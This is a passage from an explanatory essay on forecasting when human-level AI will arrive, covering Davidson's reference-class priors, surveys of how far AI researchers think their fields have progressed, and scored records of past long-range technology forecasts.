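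| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) or 1 in 50 (optimistic), and at least 1 in 3,000 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
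| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For ambitious technologies, he lists 11 past achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. The high-impact technologies of 2020 provide a check on optimistic estimates. If ten fields are each pursuing something revolutionary and each has a high yearly chance of success, the method predicts several revolutions per decade, far more than have occurred. The upper limit of 1 in 130 is based on the assumptions that two developments have transformed society so far and that such developments are more likely in years with more technological progress.

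He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Epoch AI makes the same point as a criticism, saying that the framework depends heavily on this one number, which comes from a subjective choice of reference classes.

Another problem with the list of ambitious technologies is that some of its durations measure how long an existing technology took to spread. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's report, dates ten achievements, which took 78 years on average. They include the theory of fundamental particles (1895 to 1970), the structure and workings of DNA (1927 to 1957) and the main classes of antibiotics (1900 to 1962). But the periods for computers, solar panels and steam engines run from when somebody first built or sold one to when it was in wide use. The steam engine's period runs from the first commercial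 model in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80 percent of American power. Electrification is timed the same way, from 1880 to 1960.

These four cases measure how long a working invention took to spread. For AI, the equivalent period would begin when human-level AI first existed. Excluding these cases lowers the average to about 57 years for the other six, which favours an earlier arrival of human-level AI. However, physicists in 1895 could not have announced the modern theory of particles as their goal, because they did not yet know that atoms had nuclei. Such cases show that science can advance a long way in 75 years, but not that it usually reaches a target chosen in advance.

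Davidson's final estimates combine several versions of the calculation. Counting calendar years alone gives a 4 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036. The chance is higher when counting researchers' work (8 percent) or computing power (15 percent), because he expected both to grow quickly.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Human-level AI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

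He made these estimates as of the end of 2020. If human-level AI did not arrive by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6 percent, mainly because fewer years remain.

### The next three centuries

The calendar-year version is simple enough to carry forward by hand. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N and n failed years, the chance of success within the next k years is

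k ÷ (N + n − 1 + k)

About 70 years have passed since 1956. Counting each of those years as a failure assumes that nobody had reached human-level AI, as Davidson defines it, by 2026. That definition requires the AI to cost no more than a human.

| First-trial probability | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 300 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 37% | 64% | 86% |
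| 1 in 300 | 3% | 21% | 45% | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 22% | 48% |

If research continues and human-level AI is possible, Davidson's full range therefore implies a chance of between one in five and two in three that it will arrive within 300 years. That chance is far too high to dismiss, but much lower than the near certainty that some advocates infer from four centuries of scientific success.

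Boyle's wishes can serve as a separate reference class. If 9 of the 24 goals were achieved in 360 years, the formula gives an N of about 600 and a 31 percent chance of human-level AI within 300 years. If 20 count as achieved, N is about 73 and the chance is 68 percent. The stricter count of 9 seems the better comparison for human-level AI, because a machine that does only some cognitive tasks well does not qualify. The standard for transformative machine intelligence is looser, since a partial success could still change society as much as steam power did.

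### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematics has the clearest record of declared goals. A conjecture, which is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved, has a date when somebody proposed it and sometimes a date when somebody settled it.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. To estimate how long conjectures stay open, the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to measure how long patients survive. The method divides time into stretches and calculates the share of open conjectures that stay open through each one. If 20 conjectures are still open at age 50 and mathematicians settle 5 of them before age 100, three-quarters stay open through that stretch. Multiplying the shares for successive stretches gives the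 proportion still open at any age. A conjecture that is 60 years old and unsolved counts for its first 60 years and then drops out of the calculation.

AI Impacts' sample of mathematical conjectures includes the unsolved ones, as a list of goals should. AI Impacts found that the results closely fit a curve with a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 170 that mathematicians settle a given open conjecture in a given year. At that rate, they settle 45 percent of conjectures within a century and 83 percent within three centuries.

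The steady rate is slightly surprising. If some conjectures are much harder than others, the easy ones should be resolved first and the rest more and more slowly. Growth in the number of mathematicians may have made up for the increasing difficulty. A constant chance of 1 in 170 a year would give AI an 83 percent chance of being achieved in the next 300 years. Davidson's rule with the same starting chance gives 56 percent, because under that rule 70 years of failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

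Bergal names several biases in the data. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and any conjectures that were solved recently, which would make solutions look more common than they are. But a conjecture may also become famous because it stayed unsolved for so long, which would make solutions look slower than they are. There are also few data on the conjectures that stayed open longest. Nobody knows which bias is largest, so the half-life is a rough figure even for mathematics.

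### When machines work on the problems

The rate of 1 in 170 comes from human mathematicians. AI systems have begun to settle open problems too, although some announcements have overstated what the systems did.

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the list. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers he had not known about. This literature search was useful, and it showed that a problem on any such list can stay marked as open for years after somebody has solved it.

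A firmer result came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728 on Bloom's list that the proof-checking program Lean verified. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the previous ones, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the statement it checked is the one Erdős intended and whether the answer is new.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The total therefore counts claimed results, and mathematicians will accept fewer of them as solutions to important open problems.

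Even a modest number of confirmed solutions matters for forecasting, because a base rate reflects the people and tools that produced it. Among 1,000 open problems, a yearly chance of 1 in 170 implies about six solutions a year. If machines raised that to 60, the half-life of an open problem would fall from 117 years to about 12. The new rate might not last, because machines may first solve the easy but neglected problems and then slow down on those that had defeated many good mathematicians.

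Something similar happened with protein folding. In a comment on a 2018 blog post, a reader recalled predicting in 1995 that researchers would be able to simulate protein folding within ten years, and admitted that it was still a challenge. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold could predict the final shape of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, but not how they fold. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier rate of progress would have expected a much longer wait.

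Davidson's calculation deliberately leaves out what AI can do, so these results do not belong in it. They are a reason to revise his starting probability upwards, but they come from a field where a computer can check the answer, which is not true of most cognitive work.

### The goals that nobody reached

Davidson chose his ten or eleven technologies knowing that all of them had succeeded. He acknowledges this selection bias and divides his conservative estimate by three to allow for it. This is equivalent to assuming that for every success on the list there were two forgotten failures, each lasting as long as the average success, but nobody has counted the actual failures.

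The blog post *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals* (Gelman, 2018) collects aims that proved much harder than people had expected around 1970. Mark Palko, who started the list, suggested a cure for cancer, fusion reactors, artificial hearts and AI. He thinks earlier successes had misled people. For example, engineers had gone from the atomic bomb to submarine reactors in about a decade, so fusion power seemed likely to follow the hydrogen bomb just as quickly.

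Deciding whether these goals were met also requires judgement. In 1964 the American government set out to put an artificial heart into a human by the end of the decade, and Palko counts this as a missed target. A surgeon in Houston implanted one in 1969, but it kept the patient alive for only 64 hours, until a donor heart was available. The list of unmet goals can also change. Another reader complained in 2018 that sickle-cell disease still had no cure, although doctors had known its genetic cause for more than 60 years. British and American regulators approved a gene therapy for it in late 2023.

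Including failed goals shows how much the estimate can change. A simple measure of difficulty is the total years people spent on all the goals, divided by the number of goals they reached. The table uses this figure as N in Davidson's formula, with 70 failed years for AI.

| Cases included | Years of effort per success | Human-level AI within 100 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten successes | 78 | 40% | 67% |
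| Also commercial fusion and halting ageing, both from about 1950 | 93 | 38% | 65% |
| Also perpetual motion, about 700 years of attempts | 163 | 30% | 56% |
| The same, but with ageing from the third century BCE | 380 | 18% | 40% |

Two modern failures barely change the result, because each adds only about 75 years to a total of 780. Ancient goals change it much more. Chinese emperors sought an elixir of life more than two thousand years ago, but for most of the time since then, nobody knew enough biology to make a serious attempt. Counting those centuries the same as years of modern laboratory work makes science look much worse than it is.

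The history of attempts to turn other metals into gold shows how such a count can mislead. By 1900 alchemists had failed for about 2,000 years. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, Davidson's formula would have given a 2 percent chance of success by 1950. Physicists made gold from mercury in 1941 using nuclear physics, which no alchemist had worked on. The result was commercially useless.

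Inventors failed to build a perpetual motion machine because a machine that does work forever without any source of energy would break the law of conservation of energy. Perpetual motion therefore does not belong among projects that were possible but slow. Davidson accounts separately for the possibility that a goal is impossible, giving it a starting weight that grows with each year of failure. With N at 300, a starting weight of 10 percent lowers the chance of human-level AI within 300 years from 45 to 39 percent. A weight of 20 percent lowers it to 34 percent, and a weight of 50 percent lowers it to 20 percent.

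Low weights on impossibility are easier to defend for AI. Human brains show that matter can produce general intelligence, whereas nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine. Davidson considered the objection that his method would also overestimate the chance of discovering the philosopher's stone. He answered that such a goal would get an earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and a higher weight on impossibility, because no serious scientific field is pursuing it and most experts think it cannot be done.

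That answer is reasonable, but it makes the choice of relevant history depend on the forecaster's judgement of the goal. Davidson argues that a field which keeps attracting researchers for decades is probably pursuing something achievable, so it resembles the successes more than the forgotten failures. Fusion has kept its researchers for about 75 years without producing a commercial power station, so persistence alone does not show that a field belongs with the successes.

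### Are years of research equal trials?

Critics object that research is not like repeatedly rolling a die, because each year's work builds on earlier work. Nobody could have built human-level AI in 1957, yet in Davidson's basic model the first year has a better chance of success than any later one.

He accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and tests how much it matters. In one alternative, human-level AI requires several independent achievements, such as vision, language and planning. In another, researchers must complete a series of steps in order. Both models make success very unlikely in the early years. But when he adjusts them to give the same chance of success within the first hundred years as the basic model, their yearly chances after about 50 years are within a factor of two of the basic model's. When N is 300, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2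 percent to 5.4 percent, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9 percent.

The alternative models give higher estimates than the basic model because they move probability from the early years, when success was impossible, to later ones. The difference is small because the alternatives include no assumption about how much work remains, which leaves open the possibility that researchers need only one last piece.

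Someone who believes that several independent pieces are still missing should expect a longer wait. Davidson illustrates this by giving each piece Laplace's starting chance of 1 in 2, which is overly optimistic, and assuming 64 years of failure on each. The last column extends his calculation.

| Missing pieces | All found by 2036 | By 2120 | By 2320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% | 82% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% | 68% |
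| 3 | 0.8% | 22% | 56% |

If three pieces are missing instead of one, the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 25 times lower, but the chance by 2320 is only about a third lower. The objection is therefore much stronger against a forecast of human-level AI within a decade or two than against one within centuries. It would be stronger against both if the pieces had to come in order, or if some were far harder than the rest. The number of missing pieces has to be estimated from AI research itself, not from the history of other goals.

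## Researchers' estimates of how far their field has come

One way to estimate how much work is left in AI is to ask AI researchers. Most surveys ask them when the work will be finished. Robin Hanson, who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, instead asked how far each field had come and calculated the date from the answers.

### Hanson's question

At a conference on probability in AI in 2012, the demonstration that impressed Hanson most was a program that described short videos. Human judges rated 27 percent of its sentences as true and 8 percent as describing something worth mentioning. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, estimated that his field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. At a constant pace, the time left is

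years observed ÷ fraction covered − years observed

A field that covers 5 percent of the distance to its goal in 20 years would, at that pace, need 400 years in total and have 380 left, or 180 left if it had covered 10 percent. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Over the next five years he asked other experienced researchers the same question at talks and workshops. He asked them to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because researchers can always pick out an area of good progress in hindsight. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers. The last column of the table extrapolates each answer, assuming a constant pace of progress.

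| Subfield | Researcher and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | Steady | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | Steady | 2192 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | | After 3990 |
| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | | 2093 |
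| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster recently | 2395 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster recently | 2196 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster recently | 2396 |
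| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | | After 5990 |

Constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that obeys a set of rules) was the exception. Two researchers told Hanson that programs had already passed human level at it twenty years earlier.

In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal extrapolated the answers of all of the roughly 15 experts and found a median date of 2392 for human-level AI, 372 years after 2020. An answer of 5 percent given in 2012 implies the same year. Of the nine people who also commented on the pace of progress, four thought it was speeding up, three steady and two slowing down.

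### The same question in a larger survey

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question, but did not require twenty years of experience. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human ability it had covered since they started. The dates extrapolated from their answers were far earlier than Hanson's.

| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
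|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |

Much of the gap seems to come from differences in experience, although eight people are too few to establish how much. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or that most of the progress may have been recent, in which case experienced researchers average it with slow early years. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, which supports the second explanation.

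If a field's progress has recently accelerated, the same history can support very different forecasts. Suppose a field covers 2 percent of the distance to human level in one decade and 8 percent in the next. A researcher who saw both decades and assumed their average pace would continue would calculate that 180 years remain. One who saw only the second would calculate about 112. If the pace instead keeps quadrupling every decade, the field will reach human level in 16 years.

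The two surveys also covered different people. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in 2016. Many of the 2016 respondents worked on machine learning in general or on deep learning, the method behind most recent advances. Researchers tend to move into fields that are advancing, so a sample with many newcomers probably overstates typical progress. Grace (2015) points out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that Hanson's small sample may have included slow subfields by chance. She adds that he asked people in conversation and that their answers agreed with his own opinion, so he may have influenced some of them.

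AI Impacts asked again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 19 years to human level. Half of the respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, so many of the answers cover only the period since about 2018, when language models were improving quickly. The median therefore measures the recent pace rather than the average pace over decades that Hanson wanted.

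### What the calculation assumes

The calculation needs a unit of progress, and researchers have to invent their own. Suppose a speech recognition program's error rate falls from 40 to 20 percent in 20 years, and people make errors 5 percent of the time. The program has covered 57 percent of the distance to human performance if progress is measured in percentage points, and at that rate it needs 15 more years. If progress is measured in halvings of the error rate, it has covered a third of the distance and needs 40 more years. Peter Norvig, a well-known AI researcher, gave Hanson an answer that can't be converted to a percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, while answering deeper questions was still far off.

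The extrapolation also assumes a constant pace of progress, which most respondents in the large surveys rejected. If progress keeps accelerating, the extrapolated dates are too late. They could also be too early, because the last part of the distance may be the hardest.

AI Impacts estimated a single date for human-level AI by assuming that it arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task needs every essential ability, so the date should depend on the slowest essential subfield. On Hanson's list, that could mean waiting thousands of years for computers to explain things well. However, many subfields are methods rather than abilities, and one very successful method could be enough even if the others stay far from human level. Grace and colleagues accept that no particular share of subfields corresponds to human-level AI.

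Extrapolating each subfield separately also assumes that the subfields advance independently. In 2012, researchers could reasonably expect translation and analogical reasoning to need different programs, but now a single language model does both. When one method improves many abilities together, an ability that has barely improved for twenty years can improve quickly without a breakthrough specific to it.

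The 2016 answers are a reason for caution about these estimates. Answers about machine learning as a whole implied 32 years to human level, while answers about a narrow area implied 44. The broad answers should have implied the longer time, because the field as a whole should reach human level only once every narrow area has. The two groups of researchers probably meant different things by the distance to human level.

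### Language, vision and robotics since then

By 2026, language processing would have covered about a third of the distance that remained in 1993 at Cardie's pace, or 15 percent of the distance that remained in 1996 at Kautz's. Both figures now look far too low. Grace and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index, a yearly report on the field, which found AI ahead of people on several tests of English understanding, image classification and visual reasoning. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could follow written instructions to complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, succeeding 80 percent of the time.

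A test covers only part of a field, so a score above the human average does not show that AI understands language or images as well as people do. The vision result is also an imperfect check on Hanson's list, because Meese studied how the human eye and brain process images. Even so, Kautz's estimate, extended at a constant pace, implies that language processing is still more than a century away from human level, which is hard to defend.

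AI has advanced faster in mathematics than researchers expected even in 2023. Researchers surveyed that year thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle produced the Erdős proof in January 2026, a little over two years after the survey. The proof falls short of the survey's milestone, which requires AI to prove theorems for top journals routinely and without help, but it came long before a forecaster relying on the survey would have expected it.

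Other abilities have further to go. The 2024 AI Index reported that AI still trailed people in planning and visual common sense. Husfeldt described explanation as a slow subfield, and 61 percent of respondents in 2023 thought it unlikely that users would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices by 2028. Biology experts found that judgment also remains weak in Anthropic's newest model.

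Robotic grasping was among the slowest subfields on Hanson's list, and evidence of a comparable leap there is much weaker. In 2023 researchers estimated a 50% chance that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within ten years, and they expected it to take longer before robots could wire a new house. Unless robots have improved far faster than that, they are still below human level at handling objects. Poor dexterity need not delay human-level AI, which is about cognitive tasks, but it would delay any milestone that includes manual work.

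### Direct forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most recent large set of dates, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
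- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert put it at 80 percent. Davidson's central estimate for human-level AI by 2100, which doesn't take into account what AI can do, is 20 percent. If the panelists do agree, the median expert expects this in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other forecasting questions, also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

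News reports often omit the condition, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Someone who held all the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI at 40 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by around 2057. A footnote in the institute's post also describes the milestone by a higher standard, outperforming the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work.

The panel may be too cautious about the near future. Its median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure in May 2026. If the figure doubles every 197 days, as in the slowest of METR's trends, it will pass eight hours early in 2027.

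AI Impacts collected responses for its latest published survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but didn't release it until September 2026. The table shows when respondents expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they expected a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
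|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 the estimated date for every task was 2061, so it moved 19 years closer in eight years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), only about 10 percent of the researchers who received an invitation answered. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate all the models of 2025 and 2026.

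In an online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22 percent said AGI already exists, while 52 percent said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the split suggests that researchers disagree about where the field is now as well as how fast it is moving.

### Why a date and a fraction can disagree

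While Hanson was collecting answers that implied a wait of centuries, experts who named a date were much more optimistic. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050.

Grace suggested that someone who names a date might tend to take the inside view and underestimate, as Kahneman's textbook team did, while someone who reports past progress supplies the material for an outside view. If this were the main reason for the contrast in Hanson's time, the fractions should give later dates than the direct answers in any group. But in 2016 both questions gave a median of 2056, and in 2023 the fractions implied 19 years while the direct answers gave 24. The contrast therefore probably depended more on whom Hanson asked, and how far back they remembered,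 than on the form of the question.

Grace also noted that people may mean different things by acceleration. A researcher whose field has covered 5 percent of the distance may expect that share to double every ten years and call this steady growth. The field would then reach human level in 43 years, close to the dates people named directly. Hanson's formula gives 380 years for the same answer, because it adds a fixed number of percentage points each decade.

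Researchers may also know about promising work that has not yet produced results, or expect a few fast-moving subfields to be enough. Either would justify naming an earlier date than past progress implies.

Direct answers are not stable enough to settle which method is better. In 2023, people who were given a probability and asked for the year gave a median of 17 years for every task, while those who were given a year and asked for the probability gave 34. In the 2024 survey, the dates for every task and every occupation were 56 years apart, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The published medians also depend partly on the analyst, who has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). With gaps this wide, a survey can't settle the decade in which human-level AI will arrive, though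 even the 2098 date for every occupation is less than a century away.

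## The record of past long-range forecasts

The most direct way to judge how far to trust long-range forecasts is to check old ones whose dates have passed. Researchers have scored only a handful of collections of technology forecasts that look 20 years or more ahead. The success rates differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as a success.

### Why the evidence is thin

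In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from the record.

Some old forecasts are easy to check. One from 1980 put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, which was 2 or 3 percent too high. Others can be interpreted in many ways. A 1964 forecast was that automation would produce "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. This came true in the 1990s if playing excellent chess is enough, but it failed if the machine has to reason about any subject as well as a clever person does.

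Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. One forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who tried to score it found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000 itself, so they had to guess.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. When half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the result is good if they gave each one a 50 percent chance and bad if they gave each one 90 percent. There is usually no record of what other educated people expected at the time, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster had skill or predicted only what was obvious.

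Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers of even the best-known exercises had gone back to check their forecasts. Most arguments about long-range forecasting therefore rely on anecdotes, with optimists listing a few forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing a few that failed badly. Forecasters also have little reason to be careful if they don't expect anyone to check their forecasts.

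### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast. The scale ran from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 3 ("not yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as a success if its average rating was 2 or lower.

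About 45 of the 100 forecasts succeeded. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

In computing and communications, about 80 percent of the forecasts succeeded, while in every other field the figure was below about 50 percent. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and the trend continued. This gives some support to extending performance curves, but it relies partly on hindsight, because a forecaster in 1967 had to know which trends would last. Aircraft had also been getting faster for sixty years by then, yet today's airliners fly no faster than the jets of that time.

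Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) cites a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, as the main evidence for taking this literally. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means a probability between 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have given the first hundred more than 83 percent. In their defence, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

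### What counts as a success

Military forecasters appear to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 for false to 1 for true, with partial credit in between, and at least four of them assessed each statement.

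The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to predict. Forecasts for sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

The scoring was generous. A technology counted as available if anyone in any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts too vague to assess. Some of the remaining forecasts nearly contradict each other. For example, two sources predicted that aircraft would carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, and another predicted no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. A list that includes near-opposite forecasts will usually score at least one success, regardless of what the forecasters knew.

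Kott and Perconti did not count technologies the forecasters had missed, which they consider a more serious limitation. Someone who correctly predicted ten minor improvements but overlooked the most important weapon of the period would get a perfect score.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. That study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2020, that meant between 2011 and 2029. If the forecast was for a drone that was already flying in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count it as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.

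| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | Average expert rating of 2 or better | 45% |
| Their computing and communications forecasts | 33 | The same | About 80% |
| 81 military technologies | 20–30 | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 | Correctly predicted to happen or not | 72% |
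| Fye and colleagues' long-term forecasts | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

The mental health forecasts, which Kott and Perconti also cite, were right about 13 of 18 scenarios. That sample is too small to establish much, since someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

Forecasters who are often wrong about dates can still be right about which fields will advance. Kott and Perconti judged that 72 of their 81 statements, or 89 percent, pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still active. But that standard is easy to meet. A 1960 forecast of commercial fusion power would meet it, although nobody has built a commercial fusion plant.

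After his own search, Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to the 2013 study from the same researchers, this time focused on long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the result, partly because the follow-up treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1964 forecast that a technology would be in use in 2000 can then be scored as wrong because the technology arrived in 1975.

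### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The consultancy Arb Research scored nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The three are a fairer sample than people famous for correct predictions, because they thought seriously about future technology and their fame doesn't depend on having predicted it correctly.

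That verdict is less favorable than Asimov's popular reputation. In 2014 the press widely called his 1964 description of that year highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti point out that these assessments were anecdotal. Scientific American concluded from the same forecasts that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine, and noted that even Asimov did not foresee the internet. Several technologies were held back by non-technical obstacles. Large solar power stations in deserts, for example, had to wait for political and economic conditions to change. A forecaster who correctly predicts what engineers will be able to build can therefore still be wrong about whether people will choose to build it.

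### Probabilities over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run some of the most careful studies of expert forecasts. In 2015 he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported some evidence that forecasters could do better than that.

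They used forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

(probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives 90 percent to something that does not happen scores 0.81. Saying 50 percent every time gives 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their hundred innovations 90 percent and 45 came true, their average score was about 0.45, much worse than if they had said 50 percent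 throughout.

The table shows average scores for the 25-year forecasts. The last column shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every country or border the same probability, set to the rate at which such events turned out to happen. Beating that score takes skill, because nobody could have known the rate in advance.

| Subject | Experts | Other forecasters | Actual frequency for every case |
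|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. Experts on borders did no better than other forecasters. Both sets of forecasts covered the same length of time, so predictability must also depend on how well people understand the causes. The researchers suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the conditions under which borders move.

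This is encouraging for technologies whose remaining steps are clear, but it applies poorly to human-level AI. The forecasters were predicting which countries would adopt a weapon that had existed since 1945, not when people would first invent something. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea made the change. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects and admit to posing "easy questions in a placid period of history".

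If the trend in accuracy continued out to 100 years, the nuclear experts would still beat someone who always said 50 percent. That is a weak test for rare events, because someone who always said 10 percent would pass it too. Forecasters predicting border changes would do no better than constant 50 percent forecasts soon after 50 years.

The study also found that most forecasters raised their probabilities too little when the period grew longer, even though a small yearly chance adds up over time. This mistake matters more in longer forecasts, so someone who makes it about AI could give a sensible estimate for the next decade and one that is far too low for the next century.

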